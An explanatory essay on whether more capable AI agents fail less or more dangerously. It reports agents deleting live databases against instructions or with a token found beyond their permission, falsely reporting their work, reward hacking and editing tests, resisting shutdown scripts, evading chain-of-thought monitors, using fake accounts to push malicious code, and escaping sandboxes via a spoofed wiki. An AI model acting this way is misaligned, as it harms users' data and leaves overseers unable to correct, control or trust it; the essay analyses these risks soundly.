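In spring 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people at Andon Labs did the physical work. It started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and staff talked it into discounts and free goods. Nobody recovered the money, but the agent could not have lost much more than it was given. For a second trial Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent better records of its costs and made it check prices and delivery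 times before promising anything. The shop mostly stopped losing money. But when *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom that December, journalists persuaded it to give its stock away, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent could run commands on the app's live database because Replit did not yet separate it from the development database. Lemkin had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. It deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and got it back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development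 databases from live ones automatically, made it easier to restore a backup and added a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. Lemkin's freeze protected the data only as long as the agent followed it, while a separate database keeps the live data out of reach whatever the model writes.

In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the customer data of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when a login problem stopped it. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It had no permission of its own to do this, but it used an access token it found in an unrelated file. According to the founder, Jer Crane, PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it allowed every other operation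 on the account. A single command deleted the live database in nine seconds. It also deleted the recent backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and the newest copy elsewhere was three months old. Rental firms had no booking records for customers at the counter.

Railway recovered the data within days. It also changed the command the agent had used, so that a deleted volume now stays recoverable for a time. The change protects customers from their own mistakes as well as an agent's, even if nobody is watching when the command runs.

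## Do more capable systems fail less often, or with worse results?

Agents make fewer mistakes on a given job as they improve, but people also give them bigger jobs. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks a year and fails at 2 per cent of them, and each failure costs $100. The average loss is $2,000 a year. A new version fails half as often, so its owner moves it to tasks where a failure costs $1,000:

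1,000 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $10,000

The loss is five times as large, because the stakes rose tenfold while the failure rate only halved. The loss would stay at $2,000 only if the new version failed at 0.2 per cent of its tasks.

Suppose a careful owner delegates a task only when the saving exceeds the average loss from failure. If each task saves $20 of work, the old version, which fails 2 per cent of the time, is worth using wherever a failure costs less than $1,000. The new version fails 1 per cent of the time, so the limit rises to $2,000. The average loss on the riskiest task worth delegating is still $20, but the largest single loss has doubled. Better reliability can therefore increase the tail risk even when the owner calculates correctly.

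Owners often can't estimate the risk accurately, because a short run without failures can't show that the failure rate is very low. An owner also has less reason to be careful when somebody else bears the loss, as the Dutch parents did. Anthropic's usage data show people giving Claude Code more live software to run, but not how much harm failures there cause, so it is unclear whether the potential harm is growing faster than reliability.

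### High scores for the wrong thing

A falling failure rate is reassuring only if failure is measured correctly. A system can meet the literal measure of success without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call specification gaming.

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers trained the program to maximise its points, assuming this would make it race. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way. It didn't finish the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

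*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, explains that simple programs found such tricks more or less by accident, and training reinforced them because they scored well. The same thing can happen to a large model. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins very often. OpenAI had wanted to give them a nerdy personality, and the program that scored their answers during training gave higher marks to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures.

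Specification gaming can get worse as systems become more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained programs of different sizes to drive a car joining a simulated motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but they rewarded every program for the average speed of all the cars. The smaller programs merged, while the larger, more capable ones stopped the car on the slip road, because merging slows down the more numerous cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never finished its journey.

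Language models may not follow the same pattern, because they have learned from text what people usually mean by a request, information that a boat-racing program lacks. A more capable language model might find more loopholes but also be better at recognising that nobody wanted it to use them.

Reward hacking is the other common name for this behaviour. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 did it in 0.7 per cent of runs on general software tasks and in about 30 per cent of runs on a set of harder AI research tasks. On one of the harder tasks, it eventually did so in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on the harder set because o3 could see the whole scoring program, which made the scoring easier to bypass. The difficulty of the tasks or the scaffold around the model could also explain the difference.

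Newer models have not consistently behaved better or worse than older ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes tasks in which a model could get a high score only by doing serious harm and evading oversight. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini did so on more than half of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 did so on fewer than 10 per cent, as did the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 2024 to early 2025 and fell later that year, while capability rose throughout.

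Anthropic's tests in 2026 included tasks with no honest solution, so that a model could either give up or cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the results, compares Claude Opus 4.6 with the more capable Claude Mythos Preview:

| Impossible task | Instruction about cheating | Opus 4.6 cheated | Mythos Preview cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | None | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Told not to | 37.5% | 20.0% |
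| Using a computer screen | None | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer screen | Told not to | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview, the stronger model, cheated less than Opus 4.6 in all four rows and responded better to the instruction not to cheat. Opus 4.6 cheated more on the screen tasks when given that instruction. But Mythos Preview still cheated on one in five impossible coding tasks when explicitly told not to. Impossible tasks are unusual, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a model cheats when an honest solution exists.

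Cheating may be more common when tasks are hard to complete honestly. In early 2026, METR studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of that report, 16 per cent of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. If so, counting every success would overstate how often the agents completed hard tasks honestly.

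This matters more as models take on harder work, because people find that work harder to check. Anyone watching the boat could see that it was going in circles, but a manager who receives 5,000 lines of code that pass every test may not notice that the agent changed the tests. NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to pay more attention to loopholes as models get better at solving problems.

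In a general-purpose model, cheating can also spread from one task to others. The trick with the lagoon is useless outside CoastRunners, but *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training a language model on fairly harmless cheating led it to cheat in other settings too. *Why do models task game* found that models which cheat more on agent tasks also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use software that doesn't exist. This correlation across models only weakly suggests a common cause.

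### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model can fail consistently, for example by cheating in every run of a task, or it can fail differently each time, with no discernible aim. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked which kind of failure to expect as models become more capable and take on harder tasks. The title comes from a 2023 theory by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the team, that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, so that a single goal describes their behaviour less well.

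The researchers borrowed a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy has only bias. One that reads 50 grams too heavy half the time and 50 grams too light the other half has only variance. Both have an average squared error of 2,500, but subtracting 50 grams from every reading corrects only the first.

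Statisticians usually estimate the two parts by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and gave it the same question repeatedly, normally at least 30 times, with different random choices in how it produced its answer. They then calculated the share of error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions:

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

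At 0 per cent, a model makes the same error every time, and at 100 per cent, all of its error comes from inconsistency. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured error by comparing the probabilities a model gave to each option with the right answer. Two other measures of error led to similar conclusions.

Because error-incoherence is a share, it can rise while a model improves in every respect:

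| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 60% |

The later model has a quarter of the earlier model's error, and its answers vary less. Its error-incoherence more than doubled only because bias fell faster than variance. If people gave it tasks with ten times the stakes, and harm were proportional to error, the harm from consistent errors would rise from 0.30 to 0.40 and the harm from inconsistent errors from 0.10 to 0.60. Most of the additional harm would come from inconsistent errors.

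### What the study tested and found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, the largest with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models answered multiple-choice questions on advanced science (the GPQA benchmark) and general knowledge (MMLU). They also tried to fix bugs in real software (SWE-bench), with automatic tests checking each fix, and answered questions about risky behaviour, such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

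As models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance accounted for a larger share of their error. This held for every task and leading model measured. When asked about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

Harder questions take longer, so their difficulty might have caused the inconsistency. To check this, the researchers compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. For the software repairs, they split attempts at the median number of actions. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent but about equally accurate.

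But longer reasoning doesn't necessarily cause the incoherence. When the researchers allowed the models to reason more, accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A model may reason for an unusually long time because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so a company would gain little by cutting its models off early.

Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the error. The researchers collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, as expected in theory. For the later model in the example above, averaging six attempts would cut the variance from 0.06 to 0.01 and the total error from 0.10 to 0.05. This method works for exam questions but not for actions that can't be averaged, such as an agent sending an email.

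Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were also more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size. The researchers call this last trend noisy.

A simpler experiment gave a clearer result. The researchers trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long series of steps to it consistently.

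The researchers also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by incoherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence also tended to rank higher for incoherence. This is evidence about people's impressions, and perhaps about how much there is to notice in a complicated person or company, but it is only weak evidence about how a future AI will fail.

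### A forecast of accidents

From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that capable AI systems on long, complex tasks will sometimes cause something like "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour. They think consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. They suggest two reasons, which they did not test. The first is that few of the ways a complicated system can behave amount to pursuing one fixed goal, so it is hard to train a system that does. The second is that small deviations build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them.

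If a model's errors are inconsistent, many copies of it would be less likely to fail together. An error that varies between attempts also varies between copies, so 10,000 agents would have accidents scattered throughout the year. A consistent error would affect all 10,000 whenever the same situation arose, as happened with the Waymo cars that drove into the same roadworks. Inconsistent errors are still dangerous where a single one can do irreversible damage, and they are harder to reproduce and fix.

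The researchers point out an important exception to this forecast. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the training goals were not badly specified. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that the resulting bias would dominate as capability grows and other sources of error shrink. The boat in the lagoon, for example, would have circled more reliably with more skill. The study is therefore no reason to worry less about specification gaming, and the researchers conclude that work on that problem has become relatively more important.

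The measure itself has a weakness when it compares a better model with a worse one. In the software repairs, take a single automatic test that a model's code passes with probability q:

error = 1 − q

bias² = (1 − q)²

variance = q × (1 − q)

error-incoherence = q × (1 − q) ÷ (1 − q) = q

So for one test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that passes 90 per cent of the time scores 90 per cent, and a model that passes half the time scores 50 per cent. The first model scores higher even though it fails a fifth as often and isn't more erratic in the ordinary sense. This doesn't undermine the finding about longer attempts, because those were about as accurate as the shorter ones. But it is a good reason not to treat a rise in error-incoherence between two models as a sign that the newer one behaves more erratically.

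Bias is also a poor measure of whether a system has a wrong goal. GPT-5 always failed about a third of METR's longer tasks and had mixed results on another third. By the same formula, at most about 17 per cent of its error came from variance. Most of its failures were therefore "consistent", but probably because those tasks were too hard for it. A pass-or-fail score also doesn't show whether the agent went wrong the same way each time. Researchers have to look at what the agent did to tell incompetence from a wrong goal.

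The commercial models in the experiment all date from the first half of 2025, when the best agents could finish tasks of an hour or two. The best agents can now finish tasks of about a working week. They may correct their own mistakes better, which would reduce variance, or they may accumulate more mistakes over much longer tasks. Repeating the experiment on current agents would help settle this, though running each week-long task 30 times would be expensive.

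### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic periodically publishes assessments of whether its models could cause a catastrophe, including through misalignment, where a model's aims differ from those its developers intended. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on one of these assessments, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

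Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Anthropic expects the misalignment it knows about to do little harm, and thinks it very unlikely that it has missed severe misalignment. If a model is misaligned in some situations, Anthropic considers safeguards such as monitoring "likely" to prevent a catastrophe, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if undetected misalignment affects the model's behaviour in general.

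Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

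The review is an opinion about an argument, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the review but did neither, and the changes it prompted were minor. The review strongly criticizes Anthropic's evidence, and the company's decision to let outsiders publish it makes the criticism more credible.

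The reason for a low risk matters as much as the rating. Suppose a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, enough capability to carry out the harm and a failure of the safeguards. With made-up chances of 1 in 20, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2, the risk is:

0.05 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.000025, or 1 in 40,000

Now suppose a stronger model has a 1 in 10 chance of being capable enough. If alignment and safeguards are unchanged, the risk becomes 1 in 400. Good alignment could keep the risk low as capability increases, but a risk that is low only because the model is weak has to be reassessed with each new model.

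METR's earlier work shows how the limit has been moving. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and considered the risk of catastrophic sabotage very low but not negligible. It based this partly on weeks of use without a major incident, which is reasonable evidence about that model but not about the next one. According to URIBurner's summary, METR's study of the four companies concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, in which copies run without the company's permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

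### The model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than the company's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, it was also worse than its predecessor in two ways: it did not always tell users accurately what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

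Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) adds that the model did not check back for further directions. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) attributes a similar account to The New York Times.

The two faults are worse together. If an agent exceeds its permission but reports this honestly, its user has a chance to repair the damage, as the Replit customer did once he tried restoring his database. A false account delays the repair, and the loss keeps growing until somebody finds out.

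OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as much harder than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to talk out of its safety rules, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it was also more likely to respect safety restrictions. The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more capable but behaved worse. Capability rose in both upgrades, but behaviour improved only in the first, which suggests that behaviour depends heavily on how a company trains each model and not only on how capable the model is.

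GPT-6 Astra was also harder to monitor. Companies often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra had more control over what appeared there and could sometimes evade monitors in adversarial tests. Monitors may also miss false reports because the reasoning that precedes them can look honest. *Why do models task game* describes models that wrote only that they would now summarise their work, then misrepresented it.

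OpenAI's decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a release because of an alignment test. We can't tell from it how dangerous the model was, because OpenAI set the standard itself and the news reports leave out how far the model fell short. OpenAI kept developing stronger models, said it would concentrate on making future ones safer, and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

### From the models tested to stronger ones

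Models often recognise when they are being tested and may behave better because of it, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, both found Claude Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested. During one of the Institute's tests, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about whether better training or recognition of the tests was responsible. The scores would be the same either way, but only better training would make the models safer in ordinary use.

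Researchers have measured how often particular models cheat, how consistent their errors are and how they behave in staged situations. Predicting how stronger systems will behave requires a further assumption. Hägele and colleagues assume that patterns in the models of 2025 will continue in far more capable ones, but the mixed effect of model size makes that assumption shaky. Jurkovic and colleagues reason that the risk is low today mainly because models are weak. If so, greater capability would remove some protection, but a stronger model would not necessarily be misaligned or resist correction in the way some researchers expect.

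The protection that comes from limited capability is also getting harder to verify. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, the company still rates the risk from AI that automates AI research as low, but less confidently, because its best tests have become too easy to tell strong models apart. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data from the company, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Kinniment and colleagues likewise warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. One limitation Anthropic lists for its assessment is that a model's abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

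## Does the risk grow gradually or cross a threshold, and would staying narrow avoid it?

Anthropic's caution that a model's abilities might change suddenly matters because people usually manage risk by correcting each problem as it appears. They can keep doing this if the risk grows gradually, but some researchers think it will reach a point where a single failure can't be repaired. Several have therefore proposed stopping before that point, by keeping AI narrow or preventing it from acting on its own.

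### The threshold argument

The argument has five steps:

1. People make technology safe largely by learning from its failures.
2. This works only if failures show while they are small and the technology does not work against correction.
3. A system that plans well across many domains would achieve almost any goal more reliably if it kept that goal, stayed switched on and gained resources.
4. While such a system is too weak to resist correction, it does best by behaving well, so its faults stay hidden.
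5. Once it is strong enough to resist, it acts on its goal, and people cannot undo the result.

The record of driverless cars fits the claim about learning. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes without hurting anyone, and the company and the state then kept them off freeways. But learning this way requires surviving the lessons. Suppose engineers have to see 50 failures of a new technology before they have fixed most of its faults. If 1 failure in 10,000 is beyond repair, they have a 99.5 per cent chance of getting through all 50 without one. If 1 in 100 is beyond repair, the chance is:

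0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, or about 60 per cent

The engineers are equally diligent in both cases, so the main dispute is whether, and how quickly, the share of unrecoverable failures would rise.

### Why a system might avoid being stopped

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from being changed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), calling these goals instrumental because they are useful for achieving nearly any other goal. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't value its own survival. Bostrom also argued that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a very capable system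 could have a trivial or harmful goal.

A small calculation shows how this could produce a threshold. Suppose a system values only finishing its task, and there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will stop it first. It could disable its off-switch, but if people catch it doing so, they will certainly stop it. Let d be the chance that they catch it:

chance of finishing if it leaves the switch alone = 0.95

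chance of finishing if it disables the switch = 1 − d

The system does better by leaving the switch alone as long as d, the chance that people would catch it, is above 5 per cent. It therefore looks just as obedient when d is 10 per cent as when d is 90 per cent. If a small gain in skill then lowers d from 6 per cent to 4, its best plan reverses, even though its goal is the same. Bostrom called such a reversal a treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014).

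The calculation assumes a system whose only goal is its task. If it also gave enough weight to obeying its user, it would leave the switch alone whatever the value of d. The argument therefore depends on what goals training produces, if it produces stable goals at all.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a related result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified version, a system can reach one outcome if it is switched off and any of three others if it stays on. If each of the four is equally likely to be the best outcome for the system's goal, staying on is the best choice 75 per cent of the time. With 99 outcomes available only while it is on, the figure is 99 per cent. This makes it plausible that staying on is useful for most goals. But developers don't choose goals at random, and the proof assumes perfect planning, which no trained system achieves.

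Experiments have produced something like the predicted behaviour. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model interfered with the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the interference disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, which suggests the model had misread what its user wanted most. Palisade later reported that some models, including xAI's Grok 4, sometimes interfered even when told explicitly not to.

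These results support a modest version of the claim about resistance, that training a model to finish tasks can lead it to treat a shutdown as one more obstacle. They don't show a lasting wish to survive. Hägele and colleagues' finding that longer runs produce more erratic errors is some evidence against such a wish, since a system that answers differently each time it is asked about disconnection would have trouble hiding a plan for months.

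### Do failures show while they are small?

Many faults in AI models have come to light so far. Models have cheated on tests, given false reports of their work and used fake accounts, all while METR judged that their limited capabilities were the main thing keeping the risk low. A system that concealed its faults well would not have left so much evidence. This is the best reason to doubt that the first serious failure would come without warning, though observers can only count the faults that came to light, and models often recognise when they are being tested.

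Companies can also keep small failures to themselves. Moody (2026) describes three major incidents in which agents escaped the environments meant to contain them. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board while solving tasks, and imitated an administrator's name by using a nearly identical Cyrillic letter. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before disclosing it. As with Cruise, the failure was small enough to learn from, but at first only insiders could do so.

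### How much time would there be?

The threshold argument is often confused with the intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each machine could build a better one. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement. Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, argues that general AI would threaten human existence even if an explosion were impossible. Companies and governments would still want the most powerful systems they could build, and even if a system took months or years to reach human level, institutions might respond too slowly to keep up. A system with internet access could also copy itself onto thousands of computers, which would make it hard to shut down.

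Self-improvement would shorten the time further. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expected in 2025 that AI would begin improving itself recursively within 2 to 10 years. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says that this requires no sudden jump, because a smooth curve can still be very steep. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes a year to build, and each later one takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before:

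| Time for each generation, compared with the last | Time for ten generations | Time for the last five |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 years | 3 weeks |
| Nine-tenths | 6.5 years | 2.4 years |
| The same | 10 years | 5 years |

In the first row, no regulator could study one generation of AI before the next arrived. In the second, AI still speeds up its own development, but people have time to react. Which case occurs depends on whether better AI shortens the work faster than the remaining problems get harder.

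There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR considered this substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic also told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI, according to *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company was about to sell shares and could gain from seeming close to a breakthrough, though companies also use such filings to disclose risks.

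One doubling of speed doesn't establish which row of the table applies. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff. In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), Lambert adds that the competitive culture of the leading companies amplifies every worry about AI, and that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast. The missed forecasts are a fair reason to distrust predicted dates, but they don't show that the risks are small.

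### Who decides how much power a system gets?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-known gradual view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades. They argue that inventing a method, developing products from it and getting people to adopt those products each have their own speed limits, and that an AI model doesn't change society while it exists only in a laboratory.

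Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power over one's surroundings, which is close to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes this distinction as the central point of disagreement. People who expect a threshold assume that a more capable model will become more powerful, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think power depends on institutions, incentives and regulation. They think an organisation can buy a highly intelligent system and still limit its permissions, audit it before use and monitor it afterwards. They expect this kind of control to make up a growing share of human work.

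The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest adopters will set the pace, and that the most important ones are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model the day it is finished, without the committee approval a hospital might need. The two sides also disagree about how much doctors already use AI. The project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The gap is so large that the surveys probably asked different questions or reached different kinds of doctor.

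They disagree about driving for a similar reason. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing itself, while driverless cars took over two decades because developers couldn't safely put software that drove badly on the road to collect data. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in months, so future AI might need far less data too. It may be right about learning, but showing that a fleet rarely kills anyone takes hundreds of millions of miles however quickly the software learned, and Waymo still can't show this. Adoption will stay slow where regulators or customers demand that kind of proof, but nobody demands it of a company that uses a model internally to write code.

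Organisations also don't always decide how much power a system gets. PocketOS, for example, never chose to let its agent delete live data. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that ordinary security practice would have prevented the loss, as it would have at Replit. They seem right that institutions can limit a system's power, but their optimism about safety depends on institutions doing so.

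The two sides also disagree about whether control works without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think it does, and that it needs no scientific breakthrough. For example, they would rather stop fraudulent emails with filters and browser warnings than rely on a model that refuses to write them. The AI Futures Project accepts that control is valuable while AI is near human level. But it says that relying on control against a much more capable system that is trying to defeat the controls would be like relying on ordinary computer security against a national intelligence agency. It thinks such a system must be aligned so that it doesn't try to attack.

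Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they consider, because further research might show that its true probability is zero. The AI Futures Project replies that uncertainty doesn't justify acting as if the risk were known to be low, and points to people who dismissed a coronavirus pandemic as too speculative in early March 2020. The comparison is a good argument against waiting for certainty, but it doesn't help much in estimating how probable misalignment is, because earlier pandemics had given people far more evidence about that risk.

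### The gradual view in 2026

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said they barely discussed recursive self-improvement because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system, where a better design can't remove them. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan described the framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, and named self-improvement as a possible one.

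Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, include measuring progress towards self-improvement in the programme of a new research organisation. They position themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they want to ask whether trials could be made faster. They think alignment should be only one of many defences, and that resilience, society's ability to absorb failures and recover, is the most neglected.

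They also report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended research. This suggests that people still supply something essential, though perhaps not for long. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan accepted that the agents' limits in creativity and judgement might be overcome in the near future. But he argued that even if AI does every task that someone can specify, people will still do the work between tasks, and this will let them keep control. Narayanan thinks this arrangement could break down with full self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people.

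This considerable concession accepts that there may be a threshold, but places it at the moment a company removes people from the process, not at any level of intelligence. A company could cross that threshold with a fairly modest system, or refuse to cross it with a highly intelligent one. The two camps had already agreed on some points in November 2025, when *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) opposed letting AI control critical systems autonomously or improve itself unmonitored.

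The 2026 paper has drawn little published response. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, largely agrees with it but raises the objection that organisations which redesign themselves quickly often break controls they later wish they had kept. Neely answers that doing nothing isn't neutral, because the tools arrive anyway. The objection is more serious for safety than for business strategy, because in the original essay slow adoption gives people time, and if reformers succeed in speeding up drug trials and approvals, they will remove some of it. Utah's staged prescribing trial suggests that a reform can loosen an old rule while adding new checks, though someone has to design those checks.

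Another response, *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It considers both predictions already false or about to be. If so, the original essay underestimated how far AI can surpass people at tasks that matter for power. The essay's account of how institutions adopt technology could still be right, but institutions would rely on people to control AI, and a system that persuades better than any human would be harder for them to control.

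### Narrow systems have catastrophes of their own

If there is a threshold, staying below it would not remove every extreme risk. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, argues that a different type of catastrophe dominates at each level of AI. It counts only events that would end civilisation or cause human extinction, which excludes car accidents and unemployment. For existing narrow AI, it lists accidents in critical infrastructure, help with dangerous biotechnology, and a decisive military advantage for whoever has the best narrow system. Swarms of small killer drones and a mistaken command to a robot army come next. An AI that turns against its makers appears only around human level, and one that pursues a trivial goal across the planet comes last.

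Turchin and Denkenberger's most developed narrow example is a computer virus that uses AI to write convincing emails that trick people into installing it, and to adapt itself to many kinds of machine. The danger would depend on how many machines it reached and how much harm each could do. A virus in household thermostats would be a nuisance, but one in nuclear weapon controls could be dangerous without spreading far. They add that the threat grows if superintelligence is delayed while dangerous hardware spreads. A policy of building only narrow AI could therefore prolong exposure to such viruses, unless governments also kept the most dangerous machines off shared networks.

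Turchin and Denkenberger classify possible scenarios but leave their relative probabilities to later work. Technology has also blurred the boundaries between their levels, since the obvious way to build their email-writing virus today would be with a general-purpose language model. Still, the list is consistent with the cases at Knight Capital and in drug design, where speed, reach or dangerous subject matter removed the usual limits without general intelligence. Staying narrow might still exclude programs that scheme to prevent their own repair, because in nearly all the narrow scenarios either a person chooses to attack or a machine makes a mistake.

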